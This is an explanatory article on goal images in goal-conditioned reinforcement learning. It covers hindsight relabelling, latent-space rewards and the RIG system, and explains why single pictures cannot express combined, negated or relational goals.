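# Goal images in reinforcement learning and why they are hard to combine

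## Goal images and how an agent learns to reach them

A goal image is a picture that shows an agent the result it should bring about. Instead of writing an instruction, a user might give a robot arm a photograph of the table with the cup already on its saucer. Researchers use goal images mostly in reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and mostly for robots that push, grasp or drive. The pictures are easy to make because the robot's own camera takes them. But each picture specifies a single arrangement of the world, and most of what people want could be satisfied by many arrangements. There is no obvious way to combine pictures into a goal that allows for this.

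### States, rewards and policies

In a simple example, a robot arm is mounted above a table with one red block on it. The state is the full condition of this setup at one moment, including the joint angles, the block's position and speed, and anything behind the arm that the camera cannot see. The observation is what the sensors record, which in this case is a single camera image. At each time step, the agent chooses an action, such as a small movement of the gripper. The world then changes to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A programmer could write a reward function that returns 1 when the block is in the left corner and 0 otherwise.

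A policy is the rule that turns the current observation (or the full state, if the agent has access to it) into the next action. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), by Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, uses a discount factor of 0.98 per step, so a reward of 1 counts as about 0.82 if it is ten steps ahead and about 0.36 if it is fifty steps ahead.

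A value function estimates this discounted sum in advance. Many algorithms learn a version with the action included, Q(s, a): the total to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. Given a good Q-function, the agent only has to pick the action with the highest value. The algorithm learns the function by comparing estimates one step apart. If action a earned reward r and led to state s′, then Q(s, a) ought to equal

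r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where γ is the discount factor and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. After each step the algorithm moves the left side a little towards the right.

A policy of this kind learns only one task, so to move the block to the right corner instead, the programmer would have to write a new reward function and train again. A goal-conditioned policy avoids this by taking the goal g as an input along with the current observation, and its value function becomes Q(s, a, g). The learning rule stays the same except that g appears on both sides and the reward depends on it. A single network can then handle many goals, and practice at moving the block to one spot helps the policy move it to nearby spots.

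### A goal as a description and a test

In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of agents that set their own goals, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) define a goal g as a pair consisting of a compact description and a goal-achievement function, which scores how well a state or observation satisfies the goal. The description "30 cm, 12 cm" is incomplete without a function that specifies how near the block has to be to that point.

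Goals in this sense can be strict or loose. Andrychowicz and colleagues define a function that returns 1 if a goal is achieved and 0 if it is not. In their example, an agent in a two-dimensional plane has to reach a certain x coordinate, so any point on a vertical line achieves the goal. A goal stated as a sentence can be looser still, because it can name alternatives. In the survey, image goals are at the strict end of the range, each specifying a single target point.

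A goal image is a goal description in the format of an observation. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) calls this the general-purpose choice when nobody has prior knowledge of the robot's task. A user can ask for anything the camera can show. The image doesn't supply the second half of the pair, the reward function. According to Colas and colleagues, the usual method is to pick a measure of distance between the current observation and the goal. The reward is then either the negative of that distance, so that it rises as the agent gets closer, or 1 once the distance falls below a threshold.

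### Why researchers like them

The main advantage of goal images is that nobody has to write a reward function for each task, which can be difficult. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite a project on stacking one brick on another whose cost function had five fairly complicated terms, each of which needed careful weighting. In *Unsupervised Visuomotor Control through Distributional Planning Networks* (2019), a person instead supplies one picture taken from the robot's viewpoint, and the robot learns to reach that goal through reinforcement learning. With images, the programmer also doesn't have to decide how to list the contents of a scene when the number and kind of objects vary.

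The second attraction of goal images is that a robot's own recordings supply goals to practise on. Any frame it has recorded shows something it can reach, at least from where it started. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *120 Minutes and a Laptop*, built a navigation system almost entirely on this idea. A four-legged robot wandered through a room under random velocity commands for one or two hours, storing only camera frames and the commands. Nobody labelled the data, and the training program took its goals from the stored frames.

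After two hours of recording, the larger of two versions reached its goal image in every trial in an empty room, and in 85% of trials both in a furnished office and in a bigger, more cluttered room. After one hour, the figures were 85%, 38% and 38%. Three navigation models with far more training data, but none from these rooms, succeeded in at most 25% of trials. The comparison favours the system trained on data from the test rooms, as Liu and colleagues point out, so it is better evidence of quick deployment in one place than of general skill. They also found that some frames make bad goals. A picture taken right up against a wall shows almost nothing to aim for, and performance suffered until they filtered such frames out.

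### Turning a failure into a lesson

Early in training the agent almost never reaches its goal. If the reward is −1 at every step until success, nearly every attempt earns only −1s, which give no basis for preferring one action over another. Hindsight relabelling solves this by treating the result of a past attempt as if it had been the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues explain it with a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can still learn from it.

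For the arm and the block, one relabelled episode goes like this:

1. The program draws a goal image that shows the block in the left corner. The agent acts on it for four steps and pushes the block to the middle of the table.
2. The program scores the steps against the goal image. The block never got to the corner, so the rewards are −1, −1, −1, −1. It stores all four steps in memory with that goal attached.
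3. It then takes the last camera frame, with the block in the middle of the table, and stores the same four steps a second time with this frame as the goal.
4. It recomputes the rewards. The fourth step now ends in success, so they read −1, −1, −1, 0.
5. The learning algorithm draws steps from memory, relabelled and original ones mixed, and updates Q(s, a, g).

The second copy is valid training data. The goal influenced which actions the agent chose but not how the block slid in response, so the record of what those actions did remains true under any goal. Using the copy only requires an off-policy learning algorithm, which can learn from actions chosen by another policy or by the same policy with another goal.

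Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested relabelling on a toy problem. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent has to turn a random starting row into a random target row. A standard algorithm solved rows of up to 13 bits without relabelling and rows of 50 with it, even though a 50-bit row has about 10¹⁵ possible states and the agent visits only a tiny fraction of them. They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a place beyond its reach, and pick up a box and hold it in the air. The algorithm learned these three tasks only with relabelling. It did best when the substitute goals came from random later moments in the same episode instead of only the final one, and the sliding task in particular needed this.

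### Where the idea came from

Research on changing goals began with Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993). She wanted an agent to cope with goals that change while it runs, such as a delivery robot's next address. Her follow-up, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, explains the method. The agent keeps a table of the expected number of steps from each situation to each goal, for each possible first action. After every step it can update the entries for all goals, whichever one it was pursuing, and this already contains the main idea of relabelling. She reports that the agent needed about a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning did. But the table grows with the square of the number of situations, so 100 situations and 4 actions make 40,000 entries, and camera images would make the table impossibly large. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues,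 2015) replaced the table with a neural network that takes state and goal as inputs and generalises over both. After training on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, the network could also guide an agent to goals in the fourth. Two years later, hindsight experience replay made such networks trainable when success is rare.

Neither of these last two had to deal much with recognising success in a photograph. In one experiment, Schaul and colleagues did specify goals as a grid of pixels, but each pixel was a code for "agent", "lava", "empty" or "door", so the current grid either matched the goal exactly or didn't. The robot tasks of 2017 used the object's coordinates as the goal, with a fixed tolerance. The physical robot did use a camera, but only to estimate where the box was.

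### Why comparing pixels fails

The obvious way to score how close two real images are is to subtract one from the other. A small colour image of 84 by 84 pixels is a list of 21,168 numbers, and summing the squared differences between two such lists gives a distance. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey, notes that this distance makes little sense in so large a space. An image with a single row of pixels shows why.

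Let the row have 20 pixels. The table is bright (value 1) and a dark block (value 0) covers four pixels in the middle. The goal image shows the block exactly there. Here is the squared pixel distance to the goal for some other pictures:

| What the camera records | Squared pixel distance |
|---|---|
| Block 1 pixel from its place | 2 |
| Block 2 pixels from its place | 4 |
| Block 4 pixels from its place | 8 |
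| Block 8 pixels from its place | 8 |
| No block on the table at all | 4 |
| Block exactly in place, but the table half as bright | 4 |

As long as the block doesn't overlap its target, the distance between the current image and the goal image stays the same, so an agent that moves the block from 8 pixels away to 4 gets no credit. Pushing the block off the table improves the score, because the image distance falls from 8 to 4. If the block is exactly on its target but the lamp is dimmer, the image distance is also 4, the same as if the agent had lost the block.

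*Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control* (2019) tracks the pixel distance to the goal image while a simulated agent moves around a wall to its goal. The distance stays at one noisy level until the agent is close, and it never falls to zero, even after arrival, because no two frames match exactly. In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018), pixel distance worked reasonably well for shaping a simulated rope, where the images were clean and the background never moved, but it worked badly on real images with unfamiliar objects. *Universal Planning Networks* (2018) therefore slightly overstates the problem when it calls rewards based purely on pixel errors "meaningless".

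### Encoders and latent vectors

The common remedy is to compress both images before comparing them. A neural network called an encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers, the latent vector. If training goes well, these numbers depend on things like the positions of the arm and the block rather than on noise in individual pixels. Two images with the block in nearly the same place then get nearly the same vector, even where their pixels differ.

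One standard way to obtain such an encoder is the variational autoencoder, or VAE. It consists of two networks that learn together from unlabelled images. The encoder maps an image x to a small cloud of possible latent vectors, a Gaussian distribution with a mean and a spread for each number in the list. The decoder takes a vector z from that cloud and tries to redraw the original image. Training maximises

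E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is high when the decoder redraws the image accurately. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's cloud q(z | x) departs from a fixed reference distribution p(z), usually a standard Gaussian centred on zero, and β sets the penalty's weight. The list is short, so the encoder has to drop most of the detail. The penalty makes the clouds for different images overlap around zero, with few gaps between them. The decoder can therefore turn a random vector drawn from the reference distribution into a plausible new picture.

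Nair and colleagues, whose system was an early one to learn robot skills from goal images in a VAE's latent space, take the mean of the cloud as the latent vector e(x). The reward for an observation o under goal image g is then

−‖e(o) − e(g)‖,

the negative of the ordinary straight-line distance between the two vectors. They argue that the Gaussian clouds are what give this distance a meaning, since a small distance corresponds to a high probability of the goal's latent vector given the current image. A plain autoencoder, which compresses and redraws without the penalty, has no such guarantee, and in their experiments it often produced no sensible behaviour. The rope test agrees: there the plain autoencoder's distance did no better than raw pixels, with a median error of 0.59 against 0.54.

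Instead of using a VAE, *Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (2018) trains an embedding in which the last state of an episode lies closer to that episode's goal than to a handful of decoy goals. Liu and colleagues skip this training and use DINOv3, an image network that is already trained. Their navigation agent gets a reward of 1 when the average cosine similarity between its recent frames and the goal reaches 0.8. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way.

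Each of these scores gives some parts of the image more weight than others. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021) reports that cosine distance in latent space puts a lot of weight on the robot's own position. An agent can match that quickly by moving its arm into the right pose, and the resulting policies ignored the objects. The paper's alternative is a network that predicts how many time steps separate two images. Moving the arm takes only a few steps, so the arm's pose counts for little and the objects count for more. This score weights each detail by how long it takes to change, whether or not the user cares about it.

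## Why goal images do not combine into general properties

A better distance measure gives a fairer score for how well two pictures match, but it doesn't identify which parts of the goal picture matter. Usually the user wants some property to hold, and the rest of the picture is incidental.

### Properties as sets of states

For example, a table might have a grid of three rows and three columns, with a red block and a blue block on different cells. The red block can be on any of nine cells and the blue block on any of the remaining eight, so there are 72 arrangements. For now, an overhead camera captures the whole table, and each arrangement has exactly one picture.

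Suppose the user wants the red block in a column to the left of the blue block. The two columns can be the first and second, the first and third, or the second and third, and each block can be in any of three rows. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 arrangements, and a goal image shows one of them.

The 27 arrangements together form the goal set for this property. *Where do goals come from?* (2014) defines a goal as "an equivalence set of world states" that an agent wants to achieve through its own action. The states are equivalent because variables that don't matter to the goal can take any value. *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (2024) calls the goal set S_G, and the agent has succeeded if the current state s belongs to S_G. In *Rearrangement* (2020), Batra, Chang and colleagues propose a standard benchmark in which robots have to bring a room or a table into a specified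 condition. They describe a convenient way to build the goal set, which is to list yes-or-no tests, called predicates, such as "Is the plate on the table?", and accept every end state that passes all of them.

Read literally, a goal image has a goal set with one member. Accepting near matches enlarges the set, but it still doesn't match the set the user wants. For example, if the picture shows the red block top left and the blue block in the centre, and we also accept any arrangement in which one block is a single cell up, down, left or right of its place, the set contains seven arrangements. Two of them fail the user's requirement that the red block be left of the blue one, and 22 of the 27 arrangements that meet it are still excluded.

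The picture also doesn't show which property it stands for. It fits "red is left of blue", "red is above blue", "red is in a corner", "blue is in the centre" and "the blocks touch diagonally". Even this small table has 2⁷² possible goal sets, and each arrangement belongs to exactly half of them. Most are arbitrary collections that nobody would ask for, but even among the sensible ones it is easy to pick the wrong property.

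Someone who tries to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour has the same difficulty. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese. The mouse could want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. In the paper's general version of the problem, the observer must distinguish a goal described by n propositions from one described by the same n and one more. An outcome that satisfies all n + 1 counts as a success under both.

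A programmer could make the picture stand for all 27 arrangements by pairing it with a goal-achievement function that checks only the columns. This fits the survey by Colas and colleagues, which holds that a goal description gets its meaning from this function and from the policy. But the property would then be in the function, not in the picture, and each new property would need a new function. The main reason to use goal images was to avoid that work.

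### "And", "or" and "not"

Sets of states combine easily. "Red is not in a corner" holds in 40 of the 72 arrangements, because red can be in five cells and blue in any of the remaining eight. To require both this and "red is left of blue", the programmer keeps the 15 arrangements that are on both lists. To allow either, the programmer merges the lists and gets 52 arrangements. "Red is not left of blue" holds in the 45 arrangements that are not on the "red is left of blue" list. Each of these three operations goes wrong differently with goal images.

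Suppose a user joins two goal images with "and". Image A shows red top left and blue in the centre, and image B shows red in the centre and blue bottom right. The user wants red where A has it and blue where B has it. Read literally, the goal is impossible, because each state produces only one picture from a fixed overhead camera, so no state can match two different pictures. To reach the intended result, with red top left and blue bottom right, the agent has to ignore the blue block in A and the red block in B. If it instead ignores the red block in A and the blue block in B, it has to put both blocks in the centre cell, which is also impossible. A user might also supply the same two images as examples of a single relation, with red one diagonal step up and to the left of blue. Four arrangements fit that relation, and red top left with blue bottom right isn't one of them.

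To express "or", a user might take two pictures with the blue block still in the bottom centre cell, one with the red block at the left end of the middle row and one with it at the right end. The user would accept either arrangement. If an encoder tracks the position of the block well, averaging the two latent vectors gives roughly the vector for a red block in the middle, so the agent gets its highest score for an arrangement that neither picture shows.

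Averaging raw pixels fails differently. The averaged picture has a half-strength red block at each end of the row. If a block covers n pixels, and a red pixel and a table pixel differ by 1, the squared distances to the average are:

| What the camera records | Squared distance to the averaged picture |
|---|---|
| Red at the left end | n/2 |
| Red at the right end | n/2 |
| Red in the middle | 3n/2 |
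| No red block on the table | n/2 |

The pixel average ranks both acceptable arrangements above the middle one, but removing the red block scores as well as either of them. If the user supplies three pictures with red in three different cells, the empty table scores best, at a distance of n/3 from the average against 2n/3 for each picture.

The program can handle "or" by scoring the current observation against each picture separately and keeping the best score. This combines the scores rather than the pictures, and it needs one picture for every acceptable arrangement. "Red is left of blue" takes 27 pictures on this table. It takes 189 if there is also a green block that the user doesn't care about, and 4,500 on a ten-by-ten grid with only the original two blocks. One line of research therefore uses a sample of the acceptable pictures to estimate a goal distribution that covers all of them.

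No picture of the table can express a negative goal, such as keeping red out of the corners. A picture with red at the edge shows only one of the 40 acceptable arrangements, and it looks the same as a request for that arrangement. The user could instead supply a picture with red top left and blue in the centre, labelled "not". Read literally, this excludes one arrangement and allows the other 71, including 31 with red in a corner. Rewarding the agent for its distance from the unwanted picture is no better, because the cell furthest from the top left corner is another corner, the bottom right.

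### Over-specification

The block in image A that the agent should have ignored is an example of over-specification, where a goal fixes details that the user doesn't care about. *Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge* (2025) gives a household example in which the goal is a half-full mug close to where it now stands on the front table. The amount of liquid has a fixed value, the mug's location has an allowed range, and the table's location can be anything. A photograph of the finished scene shows one value for each, and all three look equally binding.

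Most everyday goals leave many details open. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, give the example of hunger, since it hardly matters what a person eats, how, or where. Engineers also often write goals this way. *Where do goals come from?* points out that a motor controller's goal might be a single desired speed, and that a planner's goal lists a few variables and leaves the rest free. A goal image can't leave visible details open in this way, because a camera records everything in its view.

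Two recent experiments suggest that extra detail in a goal makes policies perform worse in practice. *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy* (2026) compares two policies for a robot that pushes objects. One receives a goal image and the other a more abstract visual prompt. With three objects on the table, the prompted policy succeeded at moving and grouping them in 70% of trials, compared with 40% for the goal-image policy. A person had to carry out the task first to make a goal image, which left accidental shifts in the picture. The paper suggests that the goal-image policy responded to these shifts instead of focusing on the task. This is a hypothesis, but it fits what the policy was trained to do.

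The second experiment, in *Attacca* (2026), concerns backgrounds. An agent in a simulated world has to find a target, such as a diamond or a cow, shown in a picture. If the picture comes from the same world as the agent's training run, the agent can succeed by matching the terrain and never learn what the target looks like. The researchers therefore paired each training run with a picture of the same kind of target in a different world, where matching the terrain didn't help. They then tested the agent with four goal images that had different backgrounds, for 50 episodes each. Attacca succeeded in 68% to 96% of episodes, against 8% to 28% for ROCKET-2, an earlier system they had fine-tuned for comparison. This compares whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the training pairs. Still, the method shows that the missing information has to come from the choice of training pairs, since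 the agent learned to ignore the terrain from pairs in which it was useless.

The same sensitivity appears when a program generates the goal image. In *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026), a policy succeeded in 50.3% of cases when the goal images came from an ordinary image editor, and in 73.1% after researchers trained the editor to change only the region relevant to the task. With real goal images, it succeeded in 73.6%.

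A good encoder removes some of the excess detail. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) says a goal representation should keep enough information about the goal state for the agent to act optimally, and discard whatever is irrelevant to reaching that state. A representation that meets both requirements would leave out a flickering lamp, which the agent can't control. But it would have to keep the position of the blue block, because the agent can move the block and must put it in the pictured cell to reach the pictured state. The data that train the encoder contain no information about whether the user cares where the blue block is.

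### Under-specification

A goal image can also contain too little information. If a screen hides the bottom row of the grid, and a picture shows red top left and no blue block, the blue block could be in any of the three hidden cells, so three arrangements produce the same picture. The literal goal set of an image contains every state that would produce that image. Here the position of the screen determines which states are in the set, regardless of what the user wants. If the user wanted blue in the bottom right cell, the goal is under-specified, because the image leaves open a detail that matters to the user.

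Batra and colleagues point out that an object out of view in a goal image could be in many places. It is also hard to specify that one object should be inside another, because the container may hide it. They suggest using a video of the goal scene, with camera positions chosen to resolve the ambiguity.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *FoAM*, where a robot had to put a bitter melon on a particular shelf of a locker. The goal image shows the locker closed and the melon out of sight, so it looks the same whichever shelf the melon is on. The image also over-specifies the goal of a closed locker, because it fixes the position of everything else on the table. Some of their simulated tasks are also ambiguous. "Pick the right yellow block" and "transfer the right yellow block" have the same starting view and the same final view, in which the block is gone. A policy that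 sees only images can't tell such a pair of tasks apart, so it can't average better than 50% on them.

They trained comparable policies on a sentence, on a goal image, and on both. A fourth version, the full FoAM system, received both and also learned to predict what the camera would show after its actions. They ran 50 trials per task, with these success rates:

| Goal given as | Block tasks | Locker tasks | Blocks in new colours |
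|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence only (the better of two) | 71% | 32% | 0% |
| Image only | 39% | 23% | 45% |
| Sentence and image | 81% | 51% | 11% |
| Sentence and image, with prediction | 91% | 85% | 66% |

On block and locker tasks, the image-only policy did worst of the four, as expected from the ambiguity, though the ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In the remaining categories, neither kind of goal was consistently better. Images did better on two-arm tasks (45% to 33%), and sentences did better on a mixed group (50% to 28%).

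Over-specification and under-specification need different remedies. A second camera or a video can show what is inside the locker, but it adds more details that the agent may wrongly try to reproduce. Cropping the picture removes detail but can also remove something that matters.

### What a still picture leaves out

Even a camera with a perfect view can't capture certain kinds of content in one image.

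The clearest case is a relation such as "left of". One block can be left of another in many different arrangements, but a picture can only show the two blocks in one of them.

Goals that use counts or the words "any" and "all" have a similar problem. A picture with both blocks in the top row fits "at least one block is in the top row", which holds in 42 arrangements, and "all blocks are in the top row", which holds in six. It also fits "exactly two blocks are in the top row". With only two blocks on the table, that is the same as "all", but if someone adds a third block, the two goals differ, and the old picture doesn't show which one the user meant.

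Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, built an agent that handles "any" without pictures. It works in a simple simulated world with three objects per scene, and its goals are short sentences such as "grasp any blue thing". One network estimates how well each object meets the goal. A second network combines the results with a logical "or", so the goal counts as achieved if at least one object scores above 0.5. This is possible because the agent receives a separate list of each object's type, colour, size and position, which an image does not provide. Even this agent's grammar, which covers 256 achievable goals, contains "any" but neither "all" nor "not".

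A goal image also cannot specify the order of events. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) describes a goal image as specifying where a controller should end up. If the user wants the red block to visit the centre before it goes to the corner, a picture of the last moment is the same with or without the visit. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, include time by defining a goal as a set of states together with an operator that gives a deadline: now, at the next step, or eventually. Such goals can form a sequence, where the agent has to achieve the first before the second, and sequences can be joined by "or". In the paper's example, a maintenance robot has to either carry out a series of repair steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

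A series of goal images can express a sequence, which makes "first this, then that" the easiest combination for pictures. But each picture over-specifies its step, and the series fixes an order even where order doesn't matter. Lange and Kording observe that a cook needs all the ingredients before starting but can fetch them in any order. Five ingredients can be fetched in 120 different orders, and a series of pictures shows only one of them.

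### Composing goals and composing behaviours

Goal images don't combine, and blending an agent's policies for reaching two images is unreliable too. Abel and Ho (2026) explain why in *The syntax and semantics of goals*.

They imagine a rat in a space with one big cheese and two small ones, blue and pink. Under goal A, the rat wants the big cheese and the blue one, so its best path bends to one side to collect the blue cheese on the way. Under goal B it wants the big cheese and the pink one, and the best path bends to the other side. Averaging the two paths can send the rat straight to the big cheese, past both small ones. If the rat first combines the goals, it wants all three cheeses, and the best path for that goal visits each of them. In their notation, where π* is the best policy for a goal and ⊕ stands for combining,

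π*_A ⊕ π*_B ≠ π*_(A⊕B).

The average of the two paths is rational for neither goal, even though each path was rational for its own. The same thing happens on the grid if one policy pushes the red block left and another pushes it right. The pushes cancel when averaged, and the block stays where it is. The example shows that the agent generally has to combine the goals first and then work out the behaviour, though it doesn't rule out every way of combining behaviours. The agent therefore needs goals in a form that can be combined.

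Abel and Ho describe what such a form requires by borrowing a distinction from linguistics between syntax, the rules for building longer expressions out of shorter ones, and semantics, what the expressions mean. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" differ in form but mean roughly the same as goals, since they favour the same behaviour. Any system for writing down goals therefore has to specify what its expressions refer to and how they combine. In reinforcement learning, the expressions are rewards, which add up over time, and Abel and Ho take their meaning to be a preference between policies. A camera can supply an enormous number of goal images, and each can refer to its goal set, but there are no rules for combining them.

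A grammar doesn't guarantee that a system can express everything, either. Suppose someone divides all policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones and looks for a reward function under which every acceptable policy earns more than every unacceptable one. Abel and Ho cite a theorem that in any finite environment, no such function exists for some divisions if the reward depends only on the latest step. For example, an agent meets two situations, always in the same order, and chooses left or right in each. It acts acceptably if it makes the same choice both times. A reward that depends only on the latest step can't favor both acceptable policies, because left-left earns more than left-right only if left has the higher reward in the second situation, while right-right earns more than right-left only if right does.

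Davidson and Gureckis (2024) argue in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning* that reward maximisation alone does not adequately account for goals, whether people are specifying tasks for machines or agents are setting their own. Other researchers keep rewards and add rules for combining them. Under certain assumptions, tasks defined by rewards form an algebra with "and", "or" and "not" operations.

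### Where pictures do better than sentences

Defenders of goal images can reply that their precision is an advantage. "Red is left of blue" fits 27 arrangements, while the picture shows exactly one. Batra and colleagues also say that language is typically under-specified, since several end states satisfy "move the chair to the right of the sofa". A sentence would need many measurements to describe blocks at odd angles on a real table as exactly as a photograph does. Pictures also work well for singling out one object among many of its kind. *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation* (2022) uses this strength in a navigation task, because a photograph of a couch shows which couch the user means.

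The FoAM results support the reply in one respect. When the researchers changed the colours of the blocks, the sentence-only policies never succeeded, while the image-only policy succeeded in 45% of trials. Adding the sentence to the image reduced the success rate to 11%, unless the policy had also learned to predict the outcome. Liu and colleagues explain that the policy can act on pixel differences between the current view and the goal, even if it has never seen the colour or read its name. Tests on the physical robot provide little confirmation, since the image-only policy succeeded in only one in ten trials with a new fruit and the sentence-only policy in none.

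Extra detail can also be useful. People who ask for the red block to be left of the blue one usually also want the rest of the table left as it was, though they wouldn't think to say so. Batra and colleagues have to add this requirement to their scoring as a separate "do no harm" test, which a robot fails if, for example, it disturbs objects unrelated to the task. A goal image that shows those objects in their original places already includes the requirement.

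These are good reasons to use a picture when the user wants the arrangement it shows, or the particular object. They don't help a user who would accept any of the 27 arrangements, or who wants to join two pictures by "and". The precision also depends on a rule for reading the picture. In the couch task, the agent has to go to the pictured object but doesn't have to reproduce the photograph, which may come from a different camera at a different height. The designers measure how much of the object is visible and how much of the frame it fills, and keep only pictures that score high enough on both. The agent can then treat the prominent object as the goal and the rest of the room as background. This works because every goal in the task has the form "go to this object", which the designers fixed before anyone took a picture.

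## One goal image as the whole target: Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals

In 2018, Nair and colleagues built Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals (RIG), a robot learning system that treats a single goal image as the complete description of what the user wants. As far as they knew, no one had yet trained a physical robot by trial and error to reach whatever image a user chose, without giving it object positions or a hand-written reward.

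### How RIG works

Training starts with the arm moving at random while the camera stores frames, 10,000 for most tasks and 100 for the easiest. A variational autoencoder learns to compress these frames into latent vectors, and from then on the policy and the Q-function receive only latent vectors.

The agent then practises on goals that no user has chosen. The program repeats these steps:

1. It draws a random latent vector z_g, the "imagined" goal. No photograph of this goal has to exist.
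2. It encodes the current frame, gives the result and z_g to the policy, and carries out the chosen action with some random noise added.
3. It stores the frames before and after the action, the action itself, and the goal.
4. It draws stored steps for training and changes their goals. About half get a new imagined goal, and the rest get a frame that the robot reached later in the same episode.
5. It computes the rewards for these goals and updates the Q-function and the policy.

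The program also occasionally retrains the encoder on frames from the practice phase, because an improving policy reaches situations that the random recording missed. After training, a user supplies a photograph, the encoder turns it into a latent vector, and the policy uses that vector as it would an imagined goal.

Steps 1 and 4 can draw latent vectors at random because the autoencoder's training penalty makes most random vectors correspond to plausible scenes. The latent vectors of the recorded frames never match the standard Gaussian exactly, so Nair and colleagues fit a Gaussian to them and draw from that instead.

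The reward is the negative latent distance again. For a step that ends in frame o′, it is

r = −‖e(o′) − z_g‖,

where e is the encoder. They also tried a version that divides the difference in each latent number by the encoder's spread for that number. Suppose the current vector and the goal differ by 0.5 in two places, where the encoder has a spread of 0.1 and 1. The weighted differences are then 5 and 0.5, so the first almost entirely determines the reward. The weighted version learned more slowly, and Nair and colleagues suspect that small spreads made some rewards extremely large. Their argument that the distance reflects the goal's probability fits the weighted version most directly, so the reward that worked best has the looser justification.

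RIG's encoder shortens the input, so the policy doesn't have to learn to interpret images and control the arm at the same time. The encoder also supplies the practice goals and the reward, and it makes relabelling more productive. If the reward only records success or failure, a substitute goal usually has to come from the same episode, because a stored step would get no reward under almost any other goal. A distance-based reward is usable for every goal, so the program can reuse one stored step with any number of imagined goals, without generating any images.

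### Results in simulation and on a robot

Nair and colleagues tested RIG on five simulated tasks with a seven-jointed arm: reaching a position, pushing a puck, pushing two pucks, opening a door, and picking up a small ball. For each test, they put the scene in a target arrangement, took a picture of it, and measured how far the arm and the objects ended up from their targets. The agent never received the true positions.

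"Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals" compared RIG with hindsight experience replay using pixel distance, and with two older systems that used other kinds of autoencoder. All three were adapted to the task and had an advantage because they practised on real goal images drawn from the same distribution as the test goals. A fourth system, the "oracle", received the true positions as input and for computing its reward.

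RIG consistently ended closer to the goals than the three image-based systems. On the hardest tasks, only RIG and the oracle found workable solutions. With two pucks, RIG did better than the oracle, probably because the oracle's reward had local optima, arrangements where every small change makes the score worse although a better arrangement exists further away. On the pushing task, relabelling with an equal mix of imagined goals and later frames clearly beat using either alone, and either alone beat no relabelling.

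Another test supports the claim that images work well when the number of objects varies. The agent always trained with two pucks on the table, but its performance didn't drop when it was tested with zero, one or two.

On a physical arm, RIG learned to reach positions shown in goal images after about an hour of practice and nearly matched the oracle. Learning to push a puck took about 25,000 steps. Over 15 trials, the puck stopped an average of 4.5 cm from its target, compared with 14.9 cm for hindsight experience replay with pixel distance. The test was small and used only one object, but it showed that a robot could learn from its camera alone in a manageable time.

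### What the latent distance measures

In the pushing tasks, the goal image shows the puck at its target and the robot's hand wherever it was when the picture was taken. The evaluation counts both positions, so someone who only wants the puck moved also unintentionally specifies where the hand should be.

Better compression wouldn't solve this. With a perfect encoder, the latent numbers could simply be the positions of the hand and the puck in centimetres. If the puck is exactly on target but the hand is 12 cm from its place in the picture, the reward is −12. If the hand is exactly right but the puck is 5 cm off, the reward is −5. The second result earns the higher reward, although the user would prefer the first. The distance includes every visible factor the encoder keeps, and the encoder, not the user, determines how much each one counts.

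*Goal-Directed Exploration and Skill Reuse* (Pong, 2021), a thesis by one of RIG's creators, describes a task in which a robot has to push a puck to one place and then move its hand to another. Earlier methods typically got the hand close to the right place but did much worse with the puck. Pong attributes this to a greedy strategy, since the robot may have to move its hand away from its target to push the puck. Planning intermediate goals in the latent space improved both parts. This helps the agent reproduce the whole goal image, but it doesn't help a user who only cares about the puck.

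Some encoders are designed to leave out more. *Discrete Factorial Representations as an Abstraction for Goal Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an experiment in which a robot arm moved between nine positions while video and changing light altered the background. A further step converted the latent vector into a set of discrete codes meant to capture the arm's position and leave out the background. This method can help when the unwanted detail is noise, but the hand in a pushing task isn't noise, because the robot controls it and has to use it.

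Nair and colleagues recognised the limits of goal images, writing in their closing remarks that accepting demonstrations, or more abstract descriptions such as language, would make the system more flexible for people to use and therefore more practical. Much of the later work aimed to reach single images better. Pong's thesis includes Skew-Fit, which changes the goals the robot practises. If a robot seldom opens a door by chance, the door is closed in most of its recorded frames, and so in most of its imagined goals. Skew-Fit gives rare frames more weight when it trains the model that proposes goals, so the robot practises opening the door more often. With Skew-Fit, a robot learned to open a real door with considerably less data than RIG needed.

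RIG's form of reward is also still in use. *GoalLadder* (2025), which uses vision-language models to discover goals, keeps a set of rated candidate images. Its target at any moment is a single image, the highest-rated one, which serves as the best current guess at the task. The agent earns more reward the smaller its straight-line distance to that image in latent space. GoalLadder updates the target and recomputes the rewards for stored experience only at intervals, so that a sudden or mistaken change in the top-rated image doesn't disrupt training too much.

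### Whether better goal representations help

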